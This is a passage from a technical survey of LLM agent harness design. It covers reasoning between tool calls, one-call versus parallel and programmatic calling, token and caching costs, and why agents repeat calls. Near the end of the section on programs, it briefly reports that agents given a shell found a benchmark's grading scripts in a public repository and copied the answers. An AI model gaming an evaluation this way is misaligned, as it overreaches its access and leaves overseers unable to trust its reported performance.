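They then went through each trajectory from its second turn onwards, deleting one thought at a time. They left a thought out if deleting it lowered $\ell$ by no more than a small threshold $\epsilon$ for the current action and every later one, and otherwise put it back. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on the shortened trajectories and used the same test during reinforcement learning to discourage unnecessary thoughts.

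| Benchmark | Turns without a thought | Success with skipping | Success after standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld (simulated science tasks) | 70% | 73.3% | 74.6% |
| WebShop | 56% | 53.4% | 52.0% |
| AppWorld (simulated apps) | 52% | 65.1% | 65.3% |
| DeepSearch (questions that need searches) | 6% | 35.0% | 35.8% |

On three of the benchmarks, the agent skipped more than half of its thoughts with almost no loss in performance. On search questions, it kept a thought on 94% of turns, although the thoughts became shorter. In 2022, Yao and colleagues had made the same division by hand, separating tasks that need frequent thoughts from tasks that need fewer.

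Requiring a full thought before every call is therefore wasteful for routine actions, but making thoughts optional may not be enough. When Cheng and colleagues gave the model a "think" tool without further training, it did about as well as the ordinary ReAct agent on ScienceWorld and somewhat worse on DeepSearch.

Reasoning between calls also matters in the data a model learns from. *PRIOR* (2026) reports that removing intermediate reasoning steps from training demonstrations lowered accuracy after reinforcement learning, even when the total amount of reasoning before calls was comparable. Having less text therefore does not fully explain the drop. The benefit seems to come from reasoning that connects the evidence so far to the next call.

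### Keeping earlier thoughts in the context

In the original text format, every thought stays in the context. When an API returns reasoning separately from the tool call, the harness can easily send back the calls and observations without the reasoning. On the next turn, the context then contains the model's earlier actions but not its reasons for them.

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a report on the Chinese company MiniMax's models, distinguishes three designs. In interleaved reasoning, the model reasons between tool calls and can still read its earlier reasoning. In front-loaded reasoning, it does all its reasoning before the first action, so it cannot adapt to what it observes. In what the report calls stateless reasoning, the harness removes earlier reasoning, so the model has to work out its plans and partial conclusions again each turn.

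MiniMax (2025) compared keeping and dropping earlier reasoning in its M2 model:

| Benchmark | Reasoning kept | Reasoning dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Tau² (customer service) | 87 | 64 |
| BrowseComp (difficult web searches) | 44.0 | 31.4 |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 75.7 | 67.9 |
| xBench | 72.0 | 66.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 69.4 | 67.2 |

These are large differences for a change that needs no new model. The gain on SWE-bench Verified is small, although the company's 2026 report names software engineering among the areas that benefit most. The report gives no figures for this comparison. The gain may be small because a half-repaired program already records much of what the agent has worked out.

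The model could think on every turn in both conditions, so the table only measures the value of keeping earlier thoughts in context and can't show whether thinking itself helps. MiniMax also trained M2 on trajectories that included the thoughts, so removing them gives the model contexts unlike those it learned from. A model trained differently might lose less performance. *DeepTool* (2026) provides some support from another system, which had better results on all seven of the paper's benchmarks when the agent kept its earlier reasoning.

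MiniMax advises developers to append the model's complete output to the history after each turn, including its thinking blocks. According to the company's 2025 guidance, Anthropic's API supports this, but OpenAI's older Chat Completions API had no way to send reasoning back. MiniMax added a separate reasoning field to its own version of the OpenAI API. It had found that many applications left the reasoning out even where the API accepted it.

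### Does the critique apply to current models?

The critique's best-supported finding is that success depends on worked examples similar to the task. This does not apply directly to an agent whose prompt contains no examples, but such an agent may depend on similar tasks in its training instead. Qwen3.5-9B's score on ScienceWorld rose from 18.5% to 73.3% after Cheng and colleagues trained it, and such a gain may not carry over to unfamiliar tasks. Verma and colleagues' test of swapping the examples cannot detect a dependence on training, because it changes only the prompt.

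The doubts about interleaving still apply in part. The skipping experiments suggest that an agent doesn't need a new thought before every action, especially in shopping tasks and simulated environments. But they don't support doing all the reasoning at the start, since even the agent that skipped most often wrote a thought on about three turns in ten.

The claim that the content of thoughts hardly matters looks doubtful for current models, because performance drops when developers remove a scratchpad or discard earlier reasoning. But neither version of the critique tested a model trained to reason before acting, and these newer experiments delete thoughts instead of replacing them with a placebo. Deleting a thought removes both its content and the extra computation used to write it. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* acknowledges that its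 experiment cannot show whether the scratchpad helped through extra tokens or through its separate structure. Repeating the placebo test on a current model, with thoughts of the same length but no useful content, would help separate these effects.

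## Why allow only one call per turn, and what does that cost?

A one-call limit lets the model read the result of each action before it chooses the next one. It also makes the run longer, and the model reads its whole context again on every turn. With parallel calls, the model issues several calls in one turn, before it has seen any of their results. For ten independent searches, making one call per turn can mean reading more than five times as many tokens as making all ten in a single turn.

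### What the limit gains

Without the latest result, the model may have to guess, as it would have with the ambiguous place name in the Colorado question. Guessing is worse when one call needs an exact value from another. Suppose an agent has to look up a customer's order number and then cancel the order. If it writes both calls in one turn, it has to make up the number. In a one-call loop, the number is already in the context when the model writes the cancellation.

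One call per turn also makes errors easier to trace. If a program stops working after an agent edits one file, that edit is probably the cause. After five parallel edits, the agent has to work out which one broke the program, or whether two of them conflict.

Allowing only one call per turn can also make an agent safer, because the model, the harness or a person has a chance to notice a harmful action before the next one builds on it. A harness can get part of this benefit with parallel calls by running them in order and stopping at the first error, or by asking a person to approve each one. But the model has already written the later calls by then, so it can't revise them in light of the earlier results.

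An agent can notice a bad action without fully repairing it. *E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to tidy a friend list in a simulated version of the game *Honor of Kings*. It made 46 calls over ten turns, with up to 12 in one turn. When it tried to star a particular friend, it set the wrong field, recording that the friend had starred the user. It later reread the record and set the right field, but left the wrong one set as well. Seven of eight checks passed, but the task failed because the final database had to match the answer exactly. A one-call limit might have exposed the mistake sooner, but it would not have made the agent undo it.

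### What the limit costs in tokens and time

On every turn, the model has to reread everything that earlier turns added to the context. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Toward Efficient Agents* that the output of one step becomes part of the input cost of the next.

The total is easy to work out. Let $P$ be the number of tokens in the starting context, $d$ the number that each call adds (the thought, the call and the observation), and $n$ the number of calls. After $k$ calls, the model reads $P + kd$ tokens. A one-call loop takes $n$ turns to make the calls and one more to answer, so it reads

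$$\sum_{k=0}^{n}(P + kd) = (n+1)P + d\,\frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

If the calls are independent, the model can request all of them in one turn, which reads $P$ tokens, and answer in the next, which reads $P + nd$. The total is

$$2P + nd$$

With $P = 2{,}000$, $d = 500$ and $n = 10$, the one-call loop reads $22{,}000 + 27{,}500 = 49{,}500$ tokens and the parallel version reads 9,000. In long runs, the $n^2$ term accounts for most of the tokens the one-call loop reads. With 100 calls, the one-call loop reads about 2.7 million tokens and the parallel version reads 54,000.

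There is a useful general form. If the agent spreads its $n$ calls evenly over $T$ turns and then answers, it reads

$$(T+1)\left(P + \frac{nd}{2}\right)$$

For a fixed set of calls, the number of tokens read is therefore proportional to the number of turns, counting the answer as a turn. Making two calls per turn instead of one cuts the total for ten calls from 49,500 tokens to 27,000, which is most of the possible saving.

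The formula applies when the agent needs all ten results. A one-call loop can stop early, while a parallel turn fetches all ten regardless. In the example, though, the one-call loop reads fewer tokens only if it finds the answer within two calls (7,500 tokens), because by the third call it has read 11,000.

Waiting time also adds up. If the model takes $g$ seconds to write a turn and a tool takes $s$ seconds to respond, making $n$ calls one at a time and then answering takes $n(g+s) + g$ seconds. Making the calls in parallel takes roughly $2g + s$. With four seconds for the model and two for the tool, ten calls and an answer take 64 seconds one at a time and about 10 in parallel. The real gap is somewhat smaller, since a turn with ten calls takes longer to write and the next turn can't start until the slowest tool responds.

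### What prompt caching changes

Prompt caching makes rereading the context cheaper. When a request begins with exactly the same text as a recent one, the provider reuses its earlier computation for that text and charges less for it. Agent loops benefit because each turn only adds text to the end of the previous context. According to *Silent and Costly* (2026), cached input can cost about a tenth of the standard price.

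In the example, both versions process the same 7,000 new tokens ($P + nd$). Everything else they read is repetition. If repeated tokens cost a tenth as much, the totals for ten calls are as follows:

| Calls per turn | Turns, with the answer | Tokens read | Cost with caching, in full-price tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 49,500 | 11,250 |
| 2 | 6 | 27,000 | 9,000 |
| 5 | 3 | 13,500 | 7,650 |
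| 10 | 2 | 9,000 | 7,200 |

Caching cuts the cost ratio from 5.5 to about 1.6. It also makes stopping early worth more, because a one-call loop that finds its answer by the sixth call is cheaper than ten parallel calls. But caching only shrinks the $n^2$ term to a tenth of its size, so the term still dominates in a long run. With 100 calls, the one-call loop costs about six times as much as the parallel version, even with caching.

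These figures are a good case for caching, but the savings depend on conditions listed in *Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026). In January 2026, a prompt needed at least 1,024 tokens to qualify on the OpenAI and Anthropic models they tested, and 4,096 on Google's. Anthropic charged 25% extra to write new text to the cache. Any change near the start of the context, such as an updated timestamp or a new tool definition, makes the provider recompute everything after it. Replacing old turns with a summary has the same effect. Among the models in E-Bench, cached input cost a tenth of the normal price for GPT-5.5, about a fifth for GLM-5.2 and a quarter for Hy3.

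Lumer and colleagues also measured the effect of caching on real runs, in which four models researched difficult questions with a web search tool, using a 10,000-token system prompt and 40 sessions per condition. With the best caching setup for each model, costs fell by 41% to 80%, but the time until the model began to respond fell by only 6% to 31%. GPT-4o took 9% longer to begin responding with the full context cached than with no caching, but 31% less time with only the system prompt cached.

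Caching does not reduce the number of turns or free up room in the context. The agent still waits for each tool in sequence, and the model still writes a separate thought for each call, at output prices several times higher than input prices.

### Parallel calls in practice

The benchmark by Zheng and colleagues offers a rough check on the formula. The researchers tested 11 models from different developers on 323 tasks in simulated versions of a game, a music service and a meeting service. Grok-4.5 and Seed-2.1-Pro made about two calls per turn and used an average of 1.18 million tokens per task. Models that made at least four calls per turn averaged 0.44 million.

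These are different models, so other differences between them could explain some of the gap, but one comparison makes the role of turns fairly clear. On a subset of 265 tasks, Grok-4.5 and GPT-5.5 both made about 60 calls per task, but Grok-4.5 spread them over 30 turns and GPT-5.5 over 13. Grok-4.5 used more tokens but still cost less, at $0.50 per task compared with $1.79, because GPT-5.5's prices are much higher. Price therefore matters more when a developer is choosing a model, while the number of turns matters when choosing a harness for a given model.

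*W&D* (Lin, Liew and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of the number of calls per turn while keeping the model fixed. It ran GPT-5 on the first 100 questions of BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches. The agent could search and read pages, and before each turn the harness added a message stating how many calls to make. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the average number of turns in brackets.

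| Calls per turn | Limit of 10 turns | Limit of 25 turns | Limit of 100 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 (9.7) | 55 (20.3) | 66 (45.7) |
| 3 | 48 (9.2) | 68 (16.0) | 68 (23.8) |
| 8 | 56 (10.0) | 67 (13.4) | 63 (15.2) |

When turns are limited, making more calls per turn helps, partly because an agent making eight calls per turn can search far more in ten turns than an agent making one. A fairer comparison holds the number of calls roughly constant. With one call per turn and a limit of 100 turns, the agent made about 45 calls and scored 66%. With three calls per turn and a limit of 25 turns, it also made about 45 calls and scored 68%. The test had only 100 questions, so this difference is too small to favor either setup. On this benchmark, seeing each result before choosing the next search did not visibly improve accuracy, and it tripled the number of turns.

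The savings were smaller than the token formula alone would suggest. Lin and colleagues report that the one-call agent took 1,523 seconds per question and cost $102.50 for all 100 questions, with 66% accuracy. The three-call agent took 904 seconds per question and cost $65.70 in total, with 68% accuracy. These costs include tool fees, which don't fall when the agent makes the same searches in fewer turns.

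Lin and colleagues also read through runs to see where parallel calls helped. In a question about tuition at Virginia Tech, the page-reading tool failed to load a document, and the model that summarized pages for it invented an answer. The one-call agent accepted this answer. The parallel agent had requested the same information in several ways, got answers that disagreed, and searched again. This is a good reason to request information twice, which an agent could also do over two turns, though the parallel format seems to encourage it.

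The researchers then varied the number of calls during a run. Starting with three calls per turn, dropping to two after turn 25 and to one after turn 50 gave the best score, 74%. Increasing from one to three gave the worst, 63%, and a constant three gave 68%. This is weak evidence for the plausible strategy of exploring widely at first and narrowing down later, because the average run with the decreasing schedule lasted only 23.5 turns, so a typical run ended before the first drop.

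Two open-weight models scored only slightly higher with three parallel calls per turn than with one. DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 38% to 39% and took 52 turns instead of 78. Qwen3-235B rose from 8% to 11%, but its average number of turns increased from 18 to 52.

### When calls depend on each other

Web research is a favorable case for parallel calls because many searches don't need each other's results. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ParaAgent*, tested agents on ToolBench, a benchmark of 765 tasks in which the agent has to find suitable tools among thousands and then use them. These are the success rates when each agent had two attempts, averaged over three groups of tasks:

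| Model | One call at a time (ReAct) | Parallel calls |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 30.9% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.0% | 31.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0% | 55.5% |

The parallel agents had no explicit method for working out which calls depended on others. GPT-4.1 still did slightly better with them, but Qwen3-4B did no better and Qwen3-32B did much worse.

Yue and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B to plan its calls as a dependency graph. Each planned call is a node, and an arrow runs from one call to another if the second needs the first one's output or a change that the first one makes. The agent runs every call that has no arrow pointing to it, removes those calls from the graph, and repeats. For example, to compare the populations of the towns where two authors were born, the agent first runs the two author searches together, since neither depends on another call. Their results name the towns,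 so the agent can then run the two town searches together without guessing the names. The four calls take two turns.

The trained agent, ParaAgent, succeeded on 59.9% of tasks, about twice the rate of either untrained Qwen3-4B agent and higher than GPT-4.1's rate. It averaged 3.7 turns, with about two actions per turn.

We can't credit the graph with all of this, since ParaAgent was also trained to use tools and the untrained agents weren't. A more informative experiment removed only the training reward for plans and calls that respected the dependencies. Success with a single attempt fell from 49.7% to 44.6%, and the agent took slightly fewer turns. Yue and colleagues suggest that without this reward, the agent learned to issue calls before their inputs were ready. If so, attention to dependencies accounted for about five percentage points of a much larger gain.

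The idea is older than ParaAgent. LLMCompiler, a 2024 system, borrowed it from compilers, which reorder independent operations to save time. According to *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026), LLMCompiler plans the dependencies between tasks so that independent tool calls can run at the same time. Yang and colleagues report that it improved speed, cost and accuracy over sequential calling.

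### Many calls in one program

A model can also write a short program that makes the calls, as the default agent in smolagents does. The harness returns only what the program prints. Suppose the task is to find the driest of ten cities, and the rainfall tool needs the identifier of a weather station:

```python
rain = {}
for city in cities:
    station = find_station(city)
    rain[city] = annual_rainfall(station)
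print(min(rain, key=rain.get))
```

The program makes 20 calls in one turn. Half of them depend on the other half, so ordinary parallel calls could not all run in a single turn. The intermediate results stay inside the program, so the context grows by the program and the name of one city instead of 20 observations.

The model has to specify in advance what the program does with each result. That is easy when the next step is to pass on an identifier or find a minimum, but it would not have worked for the Colorado question, where the next step depended on reading a passage. The model also can't check for errors in a result it never sees. If one station reports zero rainfall because its sensor is broken, the program prints that city as the answer.

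*When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) traces the approach to systems such as PAL, which had models write Python to solve arithmetic problems. CodeAct (2024) extended it to an agent's actions. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) reports that CodeAct raised success on tasks with several tools by up to 20% and took 30% fewer turns.

Patel and colleagues compared programs with JSON calls on 14 OpenAI and Anthropic models, using 309 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which scores whether a model makes the right calls with the right arguments. Eleven models did at least as well with programs as with JSON calls. GPT-5.6-Sol, which rose from 72.2% to 82.8%, and GPT-5.6-Terra improved the most. The other three models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini) scored 20 to 27 points lower with programs, mostly because they wrote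 the characters `\n` where a line break belonged. Averaged over all 14 models, JSON calls scored slightly higher, at 78.6% to 77.0%.

A separate set of 52 tasks used chains of 2 to 20 calls, where each call needs a value derived from the one before. On chains of 12 or more calls, programs were 18.8 points more accurate than JSON calling. They had no such advantage on short chains. Patel and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra turn that JSON calling needs for every call in the chain. Programs were also faster for 13 of the 14 models, often taking about half the time.

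The 18.8 points are limited evidence. Only ten of the 52 tasks had 13 or more calls, and over the whole set, programs did better for six models, worse for seven and equally well for one. The tools were also fake and only returned the arguments they received. In one task, the model has to find the circumference of a circle and then the perimeter of a square with sides of that length. Its program calls the circumference tool but calculates $2\pi \times 7$ itself, because the tool doesn't return the circumference. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can write out a long chain of correct calls, but not whether it can use real results along the way, which is the main purpose of a one-call loop.

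Another experiment tested how many independent calls a model can request in one turn. Claude Sonnet 5 produced every required JSON call in tasks that needed up to 70, but its accuracy fell to 75% at 72 calls and to zero at 100. When it wrote a program to make the calls instead, it was perfect at both 72 and 100, as expected, because a loop over 100 items is no harder to write than a loop over 10. GPT-5.6-Sol produced all 100 JSON calls, so the limit depends on the model rather than the format. Programs began to save tokens at about 26 calls. Below that, the longer instructions they needed used more tokens than the programs saved.

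Two other studies used tools that return real results within a simulated workplace or service. *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) compared direct calls with programs on TheAgentCompany, which simulates a software company, and APEX-Agents, which has tasks from banking, consulting and law.

| Benchmark and model | Score, direct calls | Score, programs | Tokens per task, direct calls | Tokens per task, programs |
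|---|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | 44.9% | 52.9% | 945,000 | 406,000 |
| TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | 45.3% | 45.1% | 465,000 | 242,000 |
| APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | 41.1% | 40.1% | 397,000 | 337,000 |
| APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 | 39.8% | 37.8% | 328,000 | 256,000 |

Programs saved tokens every time but clearly raised the score only once. They also failed more often. On TheAgentCompany, 65% of programs reported success, compared with 93% of direct calls. These figures count a program as one call, so a single error inside it can make all its intended work fail.

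Programs helped more in E-Bench than in the office tasks. This may be because E-Bench tasks can involve dozens of similar changes to a database, which a program can make in a loop. When Zheng and colleagues let the same 11 models run programs, all of them improved. Average success rose from about 55% to 64%, and the number of turns fell from 14.9 to 9.9. For Opus 4.8, the cost per task fell from $3.40 to $0.83. The gains were largest on tasks that required filtering or collecting a lot of data and smallest on those that required exact judgments about thresholds and availability.

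In Mak and colleagues' tests, scores rose much further when the agent had only a shell, in which it could run any command. Opus 4.8 reached 69.4% on TheAgentCompany. But a shell makes it harder to control what the agent does. During development, some agents with a shell found the benchmark's grading scripts in a public repository and copied the answers, until the researchers blocked access. Agents have fewer ways to do this when their programs can call only approved tools.

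### Choosing an arrangement

The choice depends mostly on whether the model has to read and think about one result before making the next call. If it does, one call per turn is the right design, and with caching it costs little extra on a run of about ten calls. It is also safer for actions that are hard to undo, such as sending an email or deleting a file, although none of these experiments measured how much harm it prevents. Smaller models may also need the limit, since Qwen3-32B lost nine points on ToolBench without it.

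If nothing has to happen between calls, limiting the agent to one per turn is mostly wasteful. An agent that already knows the names of the five pages it needs should request them all at once. Two or three calls per turn give much of the benefit, and the BrowseComp results give little reason to go far beyond that when the agent has plenty of turns.

Programs work best when the work between calls is mechanical, such as passing on an identifier, filtering a list or adding up totals, especially when there are dozens of calls. They require a model that writes reliable code and a sandbox, an isolated environment where a faulty program can do little damage. The program should print enough intermediate results for the model to spot a broken sensor.

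A harness can mix these arrangements within one run. For example, it could allow parallel calls and programs for tools that only read, but limit the agent to one call per turn for tools that change something. The developer then has to label every tool correctly, including those that appear only to read but also change something, such as a mail tool that marks a message as read when the agent opens it.

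## Why do agents repeat calls they have already made?

An agent that makes one call per turn sees each result before it chooses the next call, yet it often repeats a call it has already made. The best-established cause in experiments from 2026 is that the earlier call has dropped out of the context. But agents also repeat calls that are still in the context, which is harder to explain.

### What counts as a repeat

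Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, a study by researchers at Google and elsewhere, define a repeat in a way that a program can check. Let $a_t$ be the tool call on turn $t$ and $o_t$ the observation it returns. The signature of the turn is the pair

$$x_t = (\kappa(a_t), o_t)$$

where $\kappa$ normalizes the call, so that differences in spacing or in the order of the arguments don't count. Turn $t$ is an exact repeat if $x_t = x_i$ for some earlier turn $i < t$. The earlier turn can be any number of turns back. The loop rate is the share of runs with at least one exact repeat, so a run with a single repeat counts the same as a run with twenty.

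In one of their examples, Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It had a tool for finding the next unvisited server and another for marking a server as visited. The agent searched from row 3, column 0, and the tool returned the server at (3, 0). After some useful work elsewhere, the agent ran the same search twice more and got (3, 0) both times. It had not yet marked that server as visited, so the search could not return anything else. It marked the server later in the run. Had it done so after the first search, the second search could have returned a new server, which would have made the repeated call productive.

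The definition can give the wrong result for some tools. If a tool puts the current time in its output, no two observations match, so every repeat looks productive. A command that moves a robot one step forward and returns "OK" has the opposite problem, because the second call looks like an exact repeat even though the robot has moved.

Chen and colleagues also counted four looser kinds of repetition in Qwen3-8B's runs. The last column gives the odds ratio for failure in runs with the full history. A value of 2 means that runs with that kind of repetition had twice as many failures per success as runs without it.

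| Kind | Share of calls, full history | Share of calls, compressed context | Odds ratio for failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact repeat | 6.6% | 24.8% | 1.62 |
| Productive repeat (same call, new observation) | 8.9% | 10.7% | 2.00 |
| Near-duplicate (same tool, with slightly different arguments or the same observation) | 46.7% | 34.3% | 0.68 |
| Different call, but an observation already in context | 21.1% | 22.5% | 0.69 |
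| Arguments alternating A, B, A | 0.4% | 0.3% | 3.10 |

Near-duplicates were more common in successful runs, which makes sense because an agent that searches a grid one row at a time makes many calls that differ by a single number. Alternating arguments had the highest odds ratio, but only about 3% of runs contained them.

Surprisingly, productive repeats were associated with failure at least as strongly as exact repeats were. These repeats return new information, so wasted calls can't explain the association. Perhaps difficult tasks require more checking and are also easier to fail. Chen and colleagues defined loops as exact repeats because compression increased them far more than any other kind.

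Other researchers use broader definitions of repetition. The harness in *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) warns the model about identical consecutive calls, repeating patterns, and stretches of roughly similar behavior. In the third case, it warns only that the agent may not be making enough progress. That caution seems right, because near-duplicates often appear in successful runs.

### Earlier reports of looping

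In a footnote to the 2022 ReAct paper, Yao and colleagues suspected that their agent repeated itself because of greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most probable next token. They suggested trying beam search, which compares several possible continuations.

In a later, related test, Chen and colleagues had Qwen3-8B sample its tokens with some randomness (a temperature of 0.7) instead of decoding greedily. Its loop rate rose from 57.3% to 63.3%, though the runs also became about two steps longer, which gave the agent more chances to repeat itself. The test didn't include beam search, but greedy decoding is not the whole explanation.

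*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 models in eight environments. One of its categories for how a run ends, "Task Limit Exceeded", includes both agents that ran out of turns and agents that began repeating themselves for many turns, so its size doesn't measure repetition. Chen and colleagues, however, cite the study as finding that repetition was the main reason agents exceeded the limit.

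In 2025, Cemri and colleagues included step repetition in MAST, a list of ways that groups of cooperating agents fail. The list has 14 entries and comes with more than 1,600 annotated runs from seven agent frameworks, according to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026). *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives step repetition a share of 15.7% in the MAST scheme and reports it as the most common failure across the models it tested. But Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71% of its successful runs and 59% of its failed ones, so the paper suggests that some repetition is a natural part of exploring.

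Other reports link looping to particular conditions:

- *TIDE* (2026) measured a loop ratio of 32.0% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct in FrozenLake, a grid game. Tasks with more looping showed less improvement over the run.
- *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on that family of models, describes an agent playing Pokémon. Once its context had grown well past 100,000 tokens, it tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. The report calls this observation anecdotal.

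Some loops come from the harness code rather than the model's choice of call. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects and reported 74 potential loops without a reliable limit. In one project, the harness requests a plan from the model until it gets one it can parse. If no plan parses, the program never stops.

### When the earlier call is missing

Chen and colleagues ran most of their tests on CodeGym, a benchmark that turns programming problems into tasks an agent solves with tool calls. Qwen3-8B attempted 300 tasks, with up to 30 turns for each. Its loop rate was 29.0% with the full history in its context.

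They then added context compression. Whenever the history exceeded 4,096 tokens, the harness kept the instructions, the task and the six most recent messages, and replaced everything in between with a summary. Qwen3-8B wrote the summary itself and was instructed to preserve exact values and the actions it had taken. The loop rate rose to 57.3%. It was 51.0% with a looser limit of 8,192 tokens and 64.7% with a tighter limit of 2,048.

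A more direct experiment tested whether the missing record caused the repeats. The researchers took 300 moments from compressed runs, just before the agent chose its next call, and made two versions of each context, one with the agent's most recent call and its observation and one without them. They sampled eight next actions from each version. The agent repeated the call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it. The contexts were otherwise identical, so this is strong evidence that a missing record causes repeats.

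Repeating a call is often reasonable when the earlier result is no longer in the model's context. If the summary of earlier turns omits a search result that the agent needs, the agent can get it only by searching again. The harness keeps the complete log and counts an identical call as a repeat, but the model has no record of the first call.

The wording of the record matters much less than its presence. At 150 other moments, all chosen because the agent had looped there, it repeated the call 15.3% of the time with the original record, 17.6% with a one-line statement of the call and its result, and 43.3% with no record.

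Chen and colleagues tried several ways to improve the summary, without much success. The loop rate was 52.0% when summaries included a trace of every executed call. It was 62.7% when they included a ledger of past actions, which is higher than with the ordinary summary. In a full run, unlike in the deletion experiment, the record may be many turns old and part of a long list.

Compression also increased looping in Gemini models, but the size of the effect depends on the comparison. It only takes place in longer runs, and longer runs contain more loops anyway. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, comparing the compressed runs with all of the uncompressed ones gives a ratio of 2.9. Chen and colleagues therefore also compared the same tasks with and without compression:

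| Model | Loop rate on all 300 tasks, full history | Loop rate on all 300 tasks, compression on | Loop rate on matched tasks, full history | Loop rate on matched tasks, compressed | Matched tasks (those where compression took place) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3% | 34.3% | 33.1% | 61.9% | 139 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 40.0% | 52.7% | 46.5% | 65.5% | 226 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 34.0% | 36.0% | 40.8% | 47.1% | 191 |

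On matched tasks, the ratio for Gemini 3.1 Pro falls to 1.9. Even this may be slightly too high, because the researchers selected tasks whose compressed runs were long, and looping makes a run longer. The comparison over all 300 tasks avoids this problem and gives a ratio of 1.6, but it includes many short runs in which compression never happened. The increase for Flash-Lite is small enough to be chance, since each figure comes from one run per task. The Gemini runs also used a limit of only 1,400 tokens, far below what developers would normally set for these models.

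Llama-3.1-8B was an exception. Its loop rate was 44.0% with the full history and 43.7% with compression. Perhaps it used its history so little that losing some of it hardly mattered.

Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, found a similar effect with a different model and benchmark. Their agent, MiniMax-M3, worked in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps in which an agent can look up lost information again. At 590 points where the harness had compressed the context, they restored the apps to the same state and let the agent continue for up to five actions, with either the recent history or the new summary. With the summary, the environment rejected the agent's first action more often, by about 11 percentage points. Repeated calls increased by only 3 points on the first action but by more on the second. This order would make sense if the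 agent first acted on a mistaken understanding of the situation and then repeated earlier calls to check it.

They count any call made before as a repeat, even if it returned something new. They also acknowledge that their experiments don't fully separate missing information from information that the summary distorted or the agent failed to use. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) likewise reports that tighter compression made runs longer and their results less consistent.

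### When the earlier call is still in view

A missing record can't explain the 29.0% loop rate with the full history. It also can't explain the third search in the server example. That search came directly after the second, which was still in the context because the harness always kept the six most recent messages.

Chen and colleagues separated the two cases by reconstructing what the agent could see on each turn. In 25.2% of compressed runs, it repeated a call that was still in its context word for word. In another 32.1%, it repeated only calls that the harness had already summarized. The first figure is close to the loop rate with the full history, so compression seems to add the second group of loops to those that would occur anyway.

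The researchers then tested which part of a record discourages a repeat. They returned to 150 moments when the agent had looped, changed the context, and measured how often it chose the same call:

| What the context contained | Agent chose the call |
|---|---|
| The history before the agent first made the call | 73.7% |
| The same history, with a note that the agent had proposed the call | 73.9% |
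| The same history, with a note of the proposal and what the call would return | 29.0% |
| The history up to the call and its observation, with nothing after them | 4.9% |
| The full history up to the moment of the loop | 16.5% |
| The full history without the call and its observation | 53.3% |

An agent has much less reason to make a call when it already knows the result, and it is even less likely to repeat the call when it has a record of having made it. Having only planned the call has no effect.

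The rise from 4.9% to 16.5% suggests that a record loses some of its influence as later turns accumulate. But some of the rise would occur even if the record's influence never faded. The researchers chose these moments because the agent had repeated the call there, and in most cases it had not repeated the call immediately after first making it.

The agent could also tell wasteful repeats from reasonable ones to some extent. With the full record, it made the call again 51.7% of the time at 80 moments when an earlier repeat had returned something new, compared with 16.5% at the looping moments. So it uses the record, but not reliably enough. Even a small chance of repeating a call on each turn adds up over a long run. With the full history, exact repeats rose from 2.3% of the first five steps to 13.9% of steps 16 to 20.

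Uninformative observations may help to keep a loop going. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) studied an agent solving a mechanical puzzle by moving its joints. A failed move left the puzzle unchanged, so the agent saw the same state again and had no new reason to try something else. The paper suggests that this may explain the agent's loops. Making the observations less accurate raised the success rate by up to 2.85 times, possibly because the noise broke the loops simply by varying the agent's input.

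This explanation works better for the third identical call than for the second. The agent made the second call even though the first had returned something new, which gave it a reason to move on.

### The pull of repeated text

Language models tend to copy text that is already in their context. This could make an agent more likely to repeat a recorded call, even when the record includes an error message.

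Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured this in six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. He gave each model a context $C$ and a faulty call $a$, and computed the log-probability of the model writing $a$ before and after the context recorded the call and its error message. To separate the effect of the call from the effect of the message, he also tested a neutral observation, "Call recorded." The total change is then a sum of two parts:

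$$\underbrace{\log \pi(a \mid C, a, o_{\text{neutral}}) - \log \pi(a \mid C)}_{\text{effect of the recorded call}} \; + \; \underbrace{\log \pi(a \mid C, a, o_{\text{error}}) - \log \pi(a \mid C, a, o_{\text{neutral}})}_{\text{effect of the error message}}$$

If the error message worked as intended, its effect would be negative and large enough to outweigh the effect of the recorded call. In the largest model, the recorded call's effect was +11.67 and the message's was +2.24, so the message made the faulty call slightly more likely. Gumaan suggests that this is because an error message names the tool and the argument again. Across all six models, the recorded call accounted for 83% of the total effect.

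He also compared the faulty call with the correct one and two other wrong ones. On average, the faulty call's probability among these four rose from 0.06 to 0.54 once the failure was recorded in the context. With greedy decoding, the models repeated the faulty call exactly in an average of 19% of cases, up from none. The rate ranged from 43% in the smallest model to zero in two others.

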